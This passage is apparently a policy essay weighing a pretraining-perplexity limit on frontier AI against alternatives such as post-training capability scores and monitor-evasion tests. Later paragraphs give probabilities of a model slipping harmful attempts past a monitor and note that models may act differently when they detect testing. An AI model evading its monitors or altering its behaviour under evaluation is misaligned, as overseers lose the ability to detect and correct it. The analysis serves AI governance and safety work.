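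OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A small change in a smooth measure can evidently be important, but it is hard to say in advance which changes will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale.

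### Objections to a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Altman and Brockman four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

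For example, Faisal gives the losses that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, along with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
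| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit meant to rule out models that are too capable needs an upper bound.

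A limit on one measure could also push developers towards methods that it does not measure and that may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the worry that laboratories unable to improve pretraining would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Another objection is that developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model built never to produce the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every word with a Z, so a single such word in the test would make its perplexity infinite, even if the model were excellent at everything else. A tiny nonzero probability would also distort the result. If one word in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those words a probability of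 10^−100, its average loss rises by about 0.23. This raises a perplexity of 4 to about 5 without changing the model's predictions for the other words.

An auditor would notice a missing letter, but would have more trouble with a company that began training for a different objective, such as predicting several words at once, or that split text into pieces in a new way. The company might have good technical reasons for the change, so it could be unclear whether it was gaming the limit. "Gaming" is itself vague, so the exact number would depend on someone's judgement about what counts as gaming.

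Perplexity can also mislead without any gaming, because it does not always favour the more accurate model (*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026)). Suppose two models each answer four yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all four right, and its perplexity is about 1.96. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on three questions and 0.4 on the fourth, so it gets one wrong, yet its perplexity is lower, at about 1.84. This matters most near a limit, where models are close together.

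Pachocki himself listed four problems with perplexity. It is hard to compare between companies, is only distantly related to the dangers that people test for, ignores progress outside pretraining, and has an unknown floor, since nobody knows how predictable text can be. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem with a shared test set. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better algorithms during a pause without using them, then leap ahead when the pause ended or when somebody broke the agreement or stole the discoveries.

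They support the proposal anyway because they think it would slow progress somewhat, people would probably notice flagrant gaming, and an imperfect standard can be improved. This seems fair if the limit is one part of a larger agreement, but as the only limit it would fail for the reason that o3 illustrates. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, so a limit at that level would have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025.

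Downes complains that the plan is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". But a movable limit is still a limit if it binds until someone independent agrees that the condition for moving it has been met. "Sufficient safeguards" is a standard, however, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would apply it. The perplexity figure would determine when developers must stop, but the more important question of when they may continue would depend on a vague phrase, with no one named to apply it.

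### When a proxy answers the charge of arbitrariness

Replacing "dangerous" with a number ends arguments about whether a model has crossed the line, but it does not by itself justify where the line is. If no one can explain why danger should begin around a loss of 0.89 rather than 0.95 or 0.80, the critic who called "too capable" arbitrary can make the same complaint about 0.89. The number may also make the problem harder to notice, since a figure with two decimal places looks like the result of a measurement.

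A proxy works better when its scale is connected to what people care about. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research had such a connection, because most of the relevant biological changes come a little later. A test of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems can have one too. Suppose a company expects a model to make a hundred attempts at something harmful, each with the same independent chance of slipping past the monitor. If that chance is one in a hundred, at least one attempt will probably succeed, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 63%. If it is one in a thousand, the probability falls to about 10%. A company that will accept a 10% risk therefore has a reason to set the line near one in a thousand. It can do so without a reason to prefer one in 1,000 to one in 1,050.

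The tie between a measure and what matters also has to hold when people try to get round it. Nobody gains by altering the calendar to make an embryo look younger, but a developer gains a great deal by making a model look weaker. Computing power is fairly hard to disguise, but its relation to capability keeps changing. Perplexity has a steadier relation to capability but is easier to disguise. Tests of dangerous behaviour are closest to what matters, but a model may behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested, so the results need checking against other evidence.

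As Faisal describes it, Kaplan's alternative combines a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic had already begun to publish some of these measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica agrees that the share of research done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

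If a policy uses several measures, a company cannot avoid the thresholds by shifting its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the capability score would still rise. But someone must decide what happens when the measures disagree, and any formula for combining them needs weights, just as an overall score for agency does. A simple answer is to require extra safeguards if any one measure passes its threshold. This rule will sometimes apply to a harmless model, which is acceptable if the safeguards are a small burden but much less so if the rule requires a halt.

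Faisal also describes a different kind of limit, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. After training a new internal model that advances the frontier, companies would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The number of days is exact, and nobody can game it by training the model differently. The time people need to test the model would justify the range from which the number is chosen. Whether a model "advances the frontier" is still open to dispute, so a cautious company would have to wait in doubtful cases too.
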